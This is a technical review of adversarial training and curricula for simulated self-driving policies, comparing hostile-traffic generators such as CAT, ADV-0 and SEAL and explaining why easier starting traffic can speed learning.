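# Curricula and non-reactive starts in adversarial training of driving policies

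## Training in simulation and the kinds of traffic a policy meets

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path. Researchers often train policies in simulation because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and too risky there for a half-trained policy. The vehicle that the policy controls is called the ego vehicle. The other simulated cars can repeat recorded motion, respond to the ego vehicle as ordinary drivers would, or drive so as to cause a crash. Adversarial training means training on situations built to make the policy fail. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which situations to train on at each stage, usually moving from easier to harder.

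### One cut-in under four kinds of traffic

*CAT* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), a paper on adversarial training, opens with the example of a car that cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the right-hand lane. A second car, slightly ahead in the left lane, moves across three seconds into the scene. A third car follows 20 metres behind the ego vehicle at the same speed. In the original recording, a human drove the ego vehicle and slowed a little, and the merge went smoothly.

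Under log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded trajectories whatever the ego vehicle does. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) train a policy this way in *DriveMLP*, and replay the traffic lights as well. In a recorded merge, for example, the policy meets ordinary traffic if it drives as the human did. If it is ten metres ahead of where the human was, another car drives into its side. If it brakes to 11 metres per second, the car behind continues at 15 and closes the gap in five seconds. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, records many collisions under log replay once the ego vehicle departs from the recording.

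A rule-based reactive driver in the third car would brake. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used to reproduce jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

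$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable rate of braking, $s_0$ the gap in standing traffic and $T$ the driver's preferred time gap to the car ahead. Together they give $s^*$, the desired gap. With illustrative values ($v_0$ = 20 m/s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s), the third car's desired gap is about 46 metres but its actual gap is 20 metres, so it brakes at roughly 4.5 m/s².

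The IDM formula covers a single lane and accounts only for the vehicle directly ahead. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded driving (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), IDM cars keep to their recorded path and adjust only their speed along it. So the second car still cuts in, though it slows if the ego vehicle is ahead of it on that path.

A fixed-path adversary is a hostile car whose whole path is set before the episode (one run through the scene) begins. An algorithm compares candidate paths with the policy's recent drives through the same scene and picks one that would have hit the policy's car, such as a cut-in one second earlier and half a car length ahead. The simulator then replays that path unchanged, so the policy will crash if it drives as it did before but will avoid the hostile car if it eases off the throttle in time.

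Slowing down to avoid a cut-in may fail against a reactive adversary, which keeps choosing its actions during the episode. When the ego vehicle slows, the adversary can slow too and delay its cut-in until the two are level again. The policy therefore has to keep a margin for as long as the adversary is near.

### Observation, action, reward

All four versions of the cut-in can be used in closed-loop training, where the policy's actions determine what it meets next. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error in small time steps. The experiments in *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) use ten steps per second. At each step the policy receives an observation, returns an action and receives a reward, which is a single number.

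In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the policy observes a list of numbers: the ego vehicle's steering, heading and speed, the distance and direction of the next two checkpoints on its route, and the readings of 72 simulated laser beams that reach 50 metres. A car cutting in appears only as a change in some of the beam readings. The action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake.

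Their reward is $R = d - \eta c$, where $d$ is the progress towards the destination in that step, $c$ is 1 if the ego vehicle has hit something and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the collision penalty. In MetaDrive, the open-source simulator they used, the default penalty is only 1 for hitting another vehicle, compared with 10 for running off the road. In practice, a crash reduces the total reward by far more than 1, because the episode ends and the policy loses the reward for the rest of the route.

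The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and learning changes the policy's parameters to increase the expected return. Another possible reward, used by Canevaro and colleagues, measures how closely the ego vehicle matches the position and speed of the recorded human driver. This makes sense only while the surrounding traffic also follows the recording.

### The objective of adversarial training

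Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return in given traffic. Adversarial training lets an opponent choose the traffic:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ J(\pi,f),\qquad J(\pi,f)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and the function $f$ describes how the scene changes from one step to the next, including how the other vehicles move. The adversary can choose $f$ from the set $\mathcal F$. At step $t$ the scene is in state $s_t$, the ego vehicle takes action $a_t$ and the policy receives the reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. Here $T$ is the last step of the episode, not the IDM's time gap. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. $\mathbb E$ is the average over the randomness in the policy and the traffic, so $J$ is the expected return.

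In the formula's inner step, the adversary finds the cut-in on which a given policy performs worst. In the outer step, the best policy is the one that performs best on its own worst cut-in.

This is a zero-sum game, since whatever the policy gains the adversary loses. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, put it into practice with simulated robots and an adversary that applied destabilising forces at every time step, for instance to a walking robot's feet. They trained the robot's policy with the adversary held fixed, then the adversary with the policy held fixed, and repeated the cycle. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates the result that, with finitely many states and actions, the game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains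 by changing only its own. Driving has continuous positions and controls, so that guarantee does not automatically apply, and alternating training may not settle near an equilibrium.

The choice of $\mathcal F$ matters a great deal because, as Pinto and colleagues had already observed, an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. A policy learns nothing about cut-ins from a car that swerves in one metre ahead and brakes hard, because every action ends in the same crash and earns much the same return. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) therefore require every scenario to be solvable. At least one policy, not necessarily the one in training, must be able to reach a chosen minimum safe return $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ in it: $\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',f)\ge\delta_{\text{safe}}$, where $\pi'$ ranges over all possible policies. Realism is a separate requirement,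 because a cut-in can be exactly what a careless human would do and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

The literature uses "reactive" and "closed-loop" loosely, sometimes for what happens within an episode and sometimes for what happens between episodes. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planning benchmark with a "non-reactive" test, in which the other vehicles replay their recorded motion, and a "reactive" one, in which a planning model drives them during the episode. Mei and colleagues call a curriculum reactive when it picks new scenarios between episodes based on the policy's past results. The "closed-loop" in the title of Zhang and colleagues also refers to a loop between episodes. Their algorithm chooses a new hostile path based on the policy's latest drives, and the simulator then replays that path regardless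 of what the ego vehicle does.

It is clearer to ask separately whether the other vehicle responds within an episode, whether its behaviour adapts to the policy between episodes, and whether it is hostile.

| Traffic | Responds within an episode? | Adapts to the policy between episodes? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | No | No | No |
| IDM cars | Yes, mainly in speed | No | No |
| Self-play (copies or variants of the policy drive the other cars) | Yes | Yes | Not by design |
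| Fixed-path adversary, paths generated once before training | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed-path adversary, paths regenerated during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reactive adversary, its own policy frozen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reactive adversary, retrained alongside the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The term "reactive" is most useful when it refers only to traffic that changes its motion during an episode in response to the ego vehicle. The motion of non-reactive traffic, whether harmless or hostile, is fixed in advance. An adversary can adapt between episodes and still be non-reactive. For example, ADV-0, the method of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), retrains its generator of hostile paths as the policy improves, but it fixes each path before the ego vehicle moves. Adaptation between episodes matters because a policy can overfit to an opponent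 that never changes, as Pinto and colleagues pointed out.

An adversary can be more or less hostile to the policy it trains against. In a zero-sum game, its best move is almost always the largest disturbance it can produce, according to Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They also gave their adversary a partly cooperative reward so that it would adjust its strength to what the policy could learn from.

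### Measures and data

The experiments repeatedly use crash rate, the share of episodes that end in a collision, and route completion, the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle drives. The two should be read together because a car that stays still seldom crashes. Definitions differ a little between simulators. Fu and colleagues count a collision when the outlines of two vehicles overlap when viewed from above. They measure progress against the recorded drive, so a policy that continues past the recorded end point can score above 100%.

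A policy can also fail by leaving the road, which a crash rate alone does not measure. Stoler and colleagues tested two policies on the same hostile scenes, generated with the method of Zhang and colleagues. The policy trained against that method crashed in 32% of episodes, compared with 46% for the policy trained without adversaries, but it left the road in 40%, compared with 22%. Both policies reached their goal in 32% of episodes. All figures are medians over four training runs.

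Most of the scenes come from recorded traffic. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, selected for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. MetaDrive can import these scenes and run them with a learned policy driving the ego vehicle. nuPlan draws on 1,500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its reactive test, IDM controls the other cars.

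The experiments use far less data than the datasets contain. Zhang and colleagues used 500 nine-second Waymo scenes, or 75 minutes of traffic, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. Stoler and colleagues used a set of the same size and split. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also starts from 500 scenes and turns them into attacks such as sudden cut-ins. The attacks add variants of each scene, but the roads and starting positions stay the same.

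### Faster learning and better policies

In their survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) describe a curriculum as a way of sorting an agent's experience over time to speed up or improve learning. In its general form, it is a graph in which each node is a body of experience, the arrows give the order, and every path leads to the target task. Driving curricula are mostly simpler. Stoler and colleagues, for example, draw a recorded scene at random and turn it into an attack with a probability that rises during training.

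A non-reactive start is a first phase of training against traffic that is neither reactive nor hostile, usually log replay, before training adds adversaries or reactive traffic. Stoler and colleagues seem to use the phrase differently, for the start of each episode throughout training. Their hostile car begins each episode by following a chosen path exactly, then switches to a responsive hostile policy shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger.

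"Accelerate or improve" covers two claims, which Narvekar and colleagues measure separately. Time to threshold is how long the learner takes to reach a given level of performance on the target task, and asymptotic performance is the level at which it finally settles. They also ask whether time spent on the easier tasks counts towards the total, and the answer can change the result.

Suppose one policy trains against adversaries from the start and needs 800,000 steps to bring its crash rate below 30%. Another trains for 300,000 steps in log replay and then needs 400,000 against adversaries to reach the same rate. The second policy learned twice as fast if only the adversarial steps are counted, but it saved just an eighth of the total steps. If both policies level off at a crash rate of 25%, starting in log replay saved training time but added no robustness.

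Mei and colleagues report that their method needs up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compare it with. They also report fewer collisions and higher route completion in both normal and adversarial traffic. Because the method changes the attacks as well as the order in which the policy meets them, the 40.6% reduction cannot be attributed to the curriculum alone.

How robust a trained policy appears also depends on which adversary it is tested against. Stoler and colleagues point out that many studies test a policy against the same kind of adversary it was trained against. A low crash rate in such a test may mean only that the policy has learned how that adversary behaves. Cross-evaluation, which uses adversaries generated by a different method, is a harder test. For example, a policy that has learned to ease off the accelerator early for one fixed-path cut-in can pass the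 familiar test and still fail when the other car waits for it before cutting in.

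## How hostile traffic is generated and whether it reacts

A hostile car has to be dangerous and still move roughly as a real driver might. Most generators therefore start from a motion predictor, which is trained on recorded traffic to forecast where a vehicle may go next. They then search its forecasts for one that endangers the ego vehicle. CAT (Zhang et al., 2023) established this approach, and papers from 2026 still use CAT as a baseline.

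### How CAT picks a path

CAT makes one car hostile in each scene, the one that Waymo's labels mark as interacting with the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues justify using a single attacker by saying that most accidents involve two road users.

The predictor, a model called DenseTNT, receives the road map and the first second of the recording. It returns 32 candidate paths for the hostile car over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. CAT also stores the policy's last five drives through the same scene. It lays every candidate over every stored drive and checks, step by step, whether the outlines of the two cars overlap. Each candidate $i$ then gets a score:

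$$\text{score}_i=p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}q_j\,c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}0.99^{k} & \text{if path } i \text{ first hits drive } j \text{ at step } k\\ 0 & \text{if it never hits drive } j\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predictor's probability for the path. The weight $q_j$ reflects how probable the policy's own actions were along drive $j$. The factor $0.99^k$ discounts late collisions, because forecasts become less reliable with time. At ten steps per second, a collision at the end of the eight seconds counts about 45% as much as an immediate one. The simulator replays the path with the highest score, and the policy's new drive replaces the oldest of the five.

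Suppose the five stored drives have equal weight. Candidate path A, a sharp cut-in, has a probability of 0.05 and hits three of the drives at step 20. Candidate path B, a gentler drift across the lane line, has a probability of 0.2 and hits one drive at step 40.

$$\text{A: } 0.05\times\tfrac{3}{5}\times0.99^{20}\approx0.0245\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.2\times\tfrac{1}{5}\times0.99^{40}\approx0.0268$$

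Path B wins because it is four times as likely as path A in ordinary traffic. This outweighs its later collision and the fact that it would have hit only one drive in five. The margin is thin, and A would win if B's collision came at step 49 or later.

If the policy then gets past B, and its new drive replaces the only stored drive that B hit, B's score falls to zero and A ranks highest the next time this scene comes up. CAT adapts between episodes in this way, but slowly, because training picks at random from 400 scenes. Each scene comes up about once in 400 episodes, so its five stored drives span roughly 2,000 episodes, and the older ones may no longer resemble how the policy drives.

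The reason that CAT does not also react within an episode lies in its derivation. Zhang and colleagues look for the hostile path that is most probable given that a crash occurs, and split that probability with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{ego},\text{hostile}\mid\text{crash},\text{scene})\;\propto\;P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{scene})\;P(\text{ego}\mid\text{hostile},\text{scene})\;P(\text{crash}\mid\text{ego},\text{hostile})$$

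The split assumes that the ego vehicle responds to the hostile car but never influences it.

The practical version leaves out even the ego vehicle's response. The middle factor, $P(\text{ego}\mid\text{hostile},\text{scene})$, represents how the ego vehicle would drive if it met this particular hostile path. Zhang and colleagues decided against estimating it with a pre-trained predictor, because a policy in training does not drive like the humans in the data. They used the five stored drives instead, but the policy made those drives against other paths, so the score does not reflect whether it would brake on seeing the hostile car swing out.

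In exchange, CAT is faster. It takes about 3.3 seconds per scene to choose a path, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier generator that adjusts the traffic gradually by gradient descent. At those rates, 10,000 attacks take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE, so only CAT is practical for generating attacks continually while the policy trains.

### Attack rates against three kinds of ego vehicle

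*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the paper on ADV-0, compares generators by testing them on three kinds of ego vehicle. One replays the human's recorded drive, one follows the IDM car-following rule, and one runs a policy trained by reinforcement learning in log replay. Each ego vehicle first drives the scene without an attack. The generator then creates an attack on that drive, and the scene runs again with the hostile car in it. The table gives the share of scenes that end in a collision.

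| Generator | Replayed ego vehicle | IDM ego vehicle | Trained ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded traffic) | – | 19% | 17% |
| CAT | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| ADV-0 | 91% | 46% | 41% |
| SEAL | 59% | 37% | 38% |
| Rule-based path | 100% | 75% | 70% |

CAT hits a replayed ego vehicle in nine scenes out of ten because that vehicle arrives exactly where the attack predicted. The rate falls by more than half for an IDM vehicle, which can brake, and a little further for a trained policy, which can also steer. These lower rates still overstate the attack's effect, because both reacting vehicles crash in nearly a fifth of the scenes without an attack. CAT adds about 24 percentage points to the crash rate for the IDM vehicle and 20 for the trained one.

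The drop appears in other measurements too, but its size varies. Zhang and colleagues reported 91% against a replayed ego vehicle, 86% against IDM and 69% against a trained policy. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, reran CAT and found 95% against a replayed vehicle but only 30% against a trained policy. Part of the gap between 69% and 30% comes from the number of stored drives, since Zhang and colleagues used five for the figures above and the rerun used one. But they still reported 62% with a single stored drive, so the policies or the selection of scenes must also matter. These results show that a fixed path is much less effective against a car that reacts, but they don't establish a specific fraction for the drop.

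The rule-based generator also fixes the hostile path in advance, yet its hostile car hits the trained policy in 70% of scenes. Zhang and colleagues built the original version, which combines points from the ego vehicle's planned route with points from the hostile car's recorded path and draws a smooth curve through them. A car following this curve obstructs the road ahead of the ego vehicle, which can't avoid it by changing speed slightly.

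But the rule-based paths are less realistic than CAT's. Against a trained policy, Nie and colleagues gave them a penalty of 114 for physically implausible motion, compared with 3 for CAT. A high attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a generator is useful for training, because the attacks may rely on manoeuvres that no real car would make and no policy could avoid.

### ADV-0: aiming at the return and updating the generator

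ADV-0, which appeared in March 2026, keeps CAT's predictor, 32 candidates and five stored drives. It chooses the attack differently and updates the generator during training.

CAT counts only collisions, but a driving policy's reward also depends on progress and on staying on the road. ADV-0 therefore ranks candidates by the return they would leave the policy. It estimates that return, $\hat J_i$, by laying candidate $i$ over the stored drives and averaging the results, then picks a candidate at random with probability

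$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(-\hat J_i/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{32}\exp(-\hat J_m/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours the worst case. Suppose a route is 50 metres long, and the estimate gives one point per metre, adds 10 for arriving and subtracts 10 for a crash. A completed drive then scores 60 points, and a drive that ends in a crash after 15 metres scores 5. A candidate that hits three of the five drives after 15 metres has an estimated return of 27, while a candidate that hits only one of them there has 49. At a temperature of 10, ADV-0 would pick the more dangerous candidate nine times as often as the other. At a temperature of 1, it would almost never pick the milder one. In the paper's experiments, a moderate temperature worked better than either extreme.

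Ranking by return is meant to find attacks that make the policy stall or leave the road as well as crash. The estimate does this imperfectly because the stored drives are the same for every candidate. Two candidates that miss all five drives get the same estimated return, even if one would have made the policy leave the road. Still, in simulation, 21% of the attacks chosen by return ended in a failure other than a collision, compared with 8% of those chosen by collisions alone.

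The generator itself changes through preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of outputs labelled as better and worse. Here the better path is the one that leaves the policy the lower return. To keep noise out, ADV-0 uses only pairs whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths lie more than two metres apart. For a preferred path $Y_w$ and a rejected path $Y_l$, training minimises

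$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_0(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_0(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

$G$ is the probability the current generator assigns to a path, and $G_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original predictor. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the generator may move from the original predictor, and so from ordinary traffic. Minimising the loss makes preferred paths more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original predictor. Training repeats this step after every five updates of the driving policy and relabels the pairs using the policy's latest drives.

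The updates are needed because an improving policy stops failing in common situations. Its remaining failures involve paths that the original predictor rarely proposes, so even the best of 32 candidates may not expose them. After preference learning, the share of attacks involving rare types of movement rises from 14% to 25%.

The effect on collisions is smaller. Against a trained policy, paths chosen for their likelihood alone lead to a collision in 12% of scenes. Choosing among the same predictor's paths by estimated return raises this to 36%, and preference learning raises it to 41%. Most of the increase thus comes from selecting among predicted paths, which CAT already did with its own method.

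ADV-0's attack rates fall against cars that react, much as CAT's do. Poor selection of candidates could explain the fall, since the estimate used to select them ignores how the policy will react. In the ADV-0 paper, the researchers tested the estimate at four points in training by running all 32 candidates for each of 20 unseen scenes against the reacting policy, with five random seeds (12,800 simulated drives). The policy's average return was 43.2 against a random candidate, 29.9 against the one selected using the estimate, and 27.6 against the candidate that actually lowered it most. Selection using the estimate thus achieved about 85% of the possible reduction in return.

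Even the true worst case caused a crash in only 54% of scenes. Choosing candidates by collisions alone raised this to 57% but found fewer failures of other kinds. Better prediction of the policy's reaction would therefore add little. A much stronger attack would require better candidates or a hostile car that can change course after the ego vehicle has moved.

### SEAL: a hostile car that reacts

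SEAL, the method of Stoler and colleagues, gives the hostile car that ability. It begins much as CAT does, with 32 paths from DenseTNT ranked against the policy's last five drives. The ranking, however, comes from a neural network that predicts two quantities for each path and adds them together:

$$f_{\text{coll}}=\exp\left(-\frac{d}{8}\right),\qquad f_{\text{diff}}=1-\exp\left(-\frac{D}{8}\right)$$

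The smallest distance between the two cars is $d$, so $f_{\text{coll}}$ measures how close they come to colliding. $D$ is the distance between the ego vehicle's positions in the current and previous drives, summed over all time steps. An attack that forces hard braking or a swerve therefore scores well even without a crash. The second measure is coarse because, with distances in metres, a shift of ten centimetres at each of 80 steps already gives 0.63, so it distinguishes a disturbed ego vehicle from an undisturbed one much better than it distinguishes an emergency stop from a nudge.

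The reactive policy that later takes over from the winning path is built from skills, which are one-second sequences of ten actions, such as braking hard or cutting off another car. To collect them, Stoler and colleagues let IDM drive every car in simulated scenes. They used stretches of driving from the two seconds before a collision as examples of adversarial skills, and stretches that stayed on the road without a collision as examples of benign ones.

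During an attack, the policy picks an adversarial skill based on the current scene. It converts the skill into steering and acceleration step by step, using what it observes along the way, and picks another skill after one second. The original path still supplies checkpoints to head for. If the ego vehicle brakes to let the hostile car pass in front, the next skill may be to brake in front of the ego vehicle.

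Stoler and colleagues call these skills human-like, but the driving they are based on came from a car-following rule, so the evidence for that label has to come from comparing the attacks with recorded traffic. SEAL does fairly well in their own comparison. Its profile of turning, acceleration and road departures is closer to the original cars' than CAT's is, and its collisions happen at an average relative speed of 2.9 metres per second, compared with 4.1 for CAT.

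In the ADV-0 comparison, SEAL hits a replayed ego vehicle in 59% of scenes, compared with 90% for CAT. Reacting doesn't help against a car that never deviates, and leaving a path already aimed at that car can only make a hit less likely. Against a trained policy, SEAL's rate is 38%, about the same as CAT's 37%. The rerun by Nie and colleagues shows the same pattern, with SEAL at 64% against a replayed vehicle and 31% against a trained policy, where CAT reaches 30%. Reactivity seems to prevent much of the drop in hit rate that a fixed path suffers against a trained policy, but SEAL still doesn't hit trained policies clearly more often than CAT does.

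### Policies trained against SEAL

What the policy learns from an attack matters more for training than how often the attack succeeds. Stoler and colleagues trained separate policies without adversaries, against CAT and against SEAL, for one million steps each. They also trained some against GOOSE, a generator that uses reinforcement learning to alter the hostile car's recorded path over several trial runs.

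They tested every policy on attacks from all three generators and on two sets of unmodified recordings. The harder set has 100 scenes in which the interacting cars' movements rank among the most safety-relevant fifth of the dataset. Each cell below gives the percentages of episodes in which the ego vehicle reached its goal, crashed, and left the road, in that order. Each figure is a separate median, so the three need not add up to 100%.

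| Test scenes | Trained without adversaries | Trained against CAT | Trained against SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 41 / 37 / 23 | 35 / 27 / 39 | 44 / 27 / 27 |
| CAT attacks | 32 / 46 / 22 | 32 / 32 / 40 | 42 / 32 / 24 |
| SEAL attacks | 33 / 50 / 21 | 31 / 34 / 36 | 38 / 36 / 25 |
| Ordinary recordings | 48 / 21 / 28 | 50 / 15 / 36 | 59 / 15 / 27 |
| Hard recordings | 28 / 38 / 33 | 24 / 38 / 37 | 38 / 29 / 33 |

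The policies trained against SEAL reach their goal most often in every row. Stoler and colleagues report an average gain of 21.5% over the best competing method. This is a relative gain, equal to about seven percentage points.

The gain from training against SEAL rather than CAT comes mainly from fewer road departures. On four of the five test sets, the departure rate is 9 to 16 points lower after SEAL training, while the crash rates are nearly the same. On SEAL's own attacks, the CAT-trained policies even crash slightly less often. On the fifth set, the hard recordings, SEAL training also cuts crashes substantially, from 38% to 29%. This exception matters somewhat because the recordings are real situations that none of the generators produced.

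SEAL also chooses its paths differently, so the table does not show that reactivity is responsible. An ablation that replaced one component at a time gives more direct evidence. One version kept SEAL's learned ranking but had the hostile car follow the chosen path to the end. Another used benign skills in place of adversarial ones. The full method produced the best policies in all five test settings, so reacting helped in this experiment.

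Delaying the hostile car's reaction also helped. Policies trained without the opening stretch of exact path-following were weaker than those trained with the full method, probably because a precomputed path works well for bringing the hostile car into a threatening position, and reacting helps only once it is there.

### The costs of reactivity

A hostile car that keeps choosing its actions can drift into behaviour that the motion predictor would never have produced. Nie and colleagues measured this with a penalty for unnatural behaviour, which for SEAL was 3.0 against a replayed ego vehicle and 5.9 against a trained policy. CAT's penalty stayed between 8 and 9 in both cases. A hostile car seems to behave less naturally when the car it is chasing evades it. Against a trained policy, SEAL had a higher penalty than CAT for crossing lane lines (12.0 compared with 7.0).

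By the first of these measures, though, CAT's fixed paths are the less natural ones, and Nie and colleagues note that some of them have the hostile car spinning on the spot. A fixed path can be much more plausible than that. Their own generator, SAGE, starts from two fine-tuned copies of the same predictor, one that leans towards hostility and one that leans towards realism. Blending the two sets of parameters gives any mixture in between, without retraining:

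$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

SAGE's fine-tuning ranks any path that respects the map above any path that violates it, however dangerous the violating path is. At its most hostile setting, SAGE causes collisions with a trained policy in 28% of scenes, almost as often as CAT, with a lane-crossing penalty of 1.4. Much of the implausible driving in earlier attacks was therefore avoidable and added little to their success.

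Instability is a problem mainly when the adversary learns by reinforcement learning alongside the driving policy. The adversary may then settle on a single unrealistic trick. ADV-0 reports that such an adversary failed to converge in preliminary experiments when trained from scratch to produce hostile paths in recorded traffic. Nie and colleagues add that such adversaries tend to exploit loopholes in their reward, for instance by moving erratically, and that one trained against a particular driving policy may pose little challenge to another. SEAL avoids most of these problems by learning its skills in advance, but the skills therefore do not become more challenging as the policy improves.

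Computation is another constraint, because the adversary's model has to run throughout the episode. This is practical with small networks, as SEAL's million-step training runs show. Diffusion models are much harder to use this way because they build realistic traffic by removing noise from a random starting point over many passes. Nie and colleagues consider them currently too slow to generate attacks during training.

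Reactivity also makes it harder to check that a scenario is solvable. If the hostile car's path is fixed, a program can search for a way to avoid it, and the answer holds for every later replay. If the adversary reacts, each evasive manoeuvre changes what the hostile car does next, so the program has to simulate every option together with the adversary's response. If the adversary is retrained, the program has to repeat the check.

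## Why an easier start can speed learning

CAT's attacks still cause collisions in 37% of scenes for a policy that has already learned to drive in log replay. A policy at the start of training steers almost at random, so it would have little chance of avoiding the same attacks. Easier traffic could speed up its learning because the policy succeeds often enough for training to distinguish good actions from bad ones, the traffic stays the same while the policy learns the basics, and each step takes less computation to simulate.

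### The learning signal

Suppose that one decision settles whether the ego vehicle gets through a scene, such as whether to ease off when a car cuts in. A single adjustable number $z$, called a logit, sets the probability $p$ that the policy decides correctly. A success earns 1 and a crash earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$ itself. Learning changes $z$ in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which $p$ rises with $z$:

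$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

If the policy succeeds against an adversary 2% of the time, the gradient is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If it succeeds half the time in log replay, the gradient is 0.25, about 13 times larger. In a scene where no action avoids the crash, the chance of success is zero for every value of $z$, so the gradient is also zero.

The gradient is small because the policy rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 2%, it succeeds once every 50 episodes on average, and about 36% of 50-episode batches contain no successful example to learn from.

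Progress is therefore slowest at the beginning. If each update raises $z$ by exactly the gradient, going from a 2% success rate to 50% takes about 58 updates, and going on to 90% takes only 13 more. Getting from 2% to 10% alone takes about 44 of the 71 updates.

An easy start can remove that stretch, but only if what the policy learns in log replay also helps it against the adversary. The practice saves those 44 updates if it raises the success rate against attacks from 2% to 10%, but it saves nothing if the rate stays at 2%, however large the gradient was in the easier traffic. The 13-fold difference compares two separate tasks, which the toy model does not link. Holding a lane and making progress along a route probably carry over, but leaving room for a car about to swerve may not, because recorded cars don't aim at the ego vehicle.

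Easier traffic also stops being useful once the policy succeeds almost every time, since $p(1-p)$ is as small at 98% as it is at 2%. The policy that crashed in 37% of scenes under CAT's attacks crashed in 17% of the same scenes without them. If each scene came down to a single decision, the gradient would be about 0.23 in the attacked scenes and 0.14 in the recorded ones, so the attacks would already give that policy a stronger training signal than log replay.

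Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of six learning methods tested in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, behaves much like the toy model. GRPO runs the policy several times from the same starting point and scores each run against the group's average. The ADV-0 experiments used groups of six. If only success and failure counted, a policy with a 2% success rate would fail all six runs 89% of the time. Every run would then score the same as the average, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. At a 50% success rate, all six runs would end the same way only 3% of the time.

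The toy model counts only success and failure, but driving rewards usually include more. ADV-0's reward also adds one point per metre of progress, so a crash after 40 metres scores 25 points more than a crash after 15, before any bonus for speed. A policy that crashes every time can still learn from that difference, so dense rewards make an easy start less necessary than one would infer from the 13-fold figure.

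Unsolvable scenes can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a crash is unavoidable two seconds into a scene, and the car earns one point per metre travelled. A car travelling at 15 metres per second earns 30 points before the impact and a car at 10 metres per second earns 20, and both lose the same 10 points for crashing. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for driving into the crash faster, which is one reason to filter out unsolvable scenes.

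A further difficulty is deciding which actions to blame, because a crash usually comes at the end of a drive. When the ADV-0 researchers gave every action in a GRPO run the run's overall score, the good driving before a crash received the same low score as the mistake that caused it. Training became unstable and the policy eventually collapsed. They fixed this by scoring each action only on the rewards that came after it, compared with the other runs at the same time step:

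$$A_{t,i}=\frac{R_{t,i}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $R_{t,i}$ is the discounted reward that run $i$ collects from step $t$ onwards, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over the six runs. After a run crashes, it counts as zero, so merely staying on the road shows up as an advantage. The fix did not change the traffic or its order. So some of the instability that people might blame on hard opponents can come from how an algorithm assigns credit, and an easier start would only hide it.

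### A moving target

Most of the algorithms also train a critic, a network that predicts the return the policy can expect from its current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. In log replay, the traffic is the same on every visit to a scene, so the critic only has to adjust to changes in the policy. When the adversary changes too, the critic's predictions go out of date even in situations it has been trained on many times.

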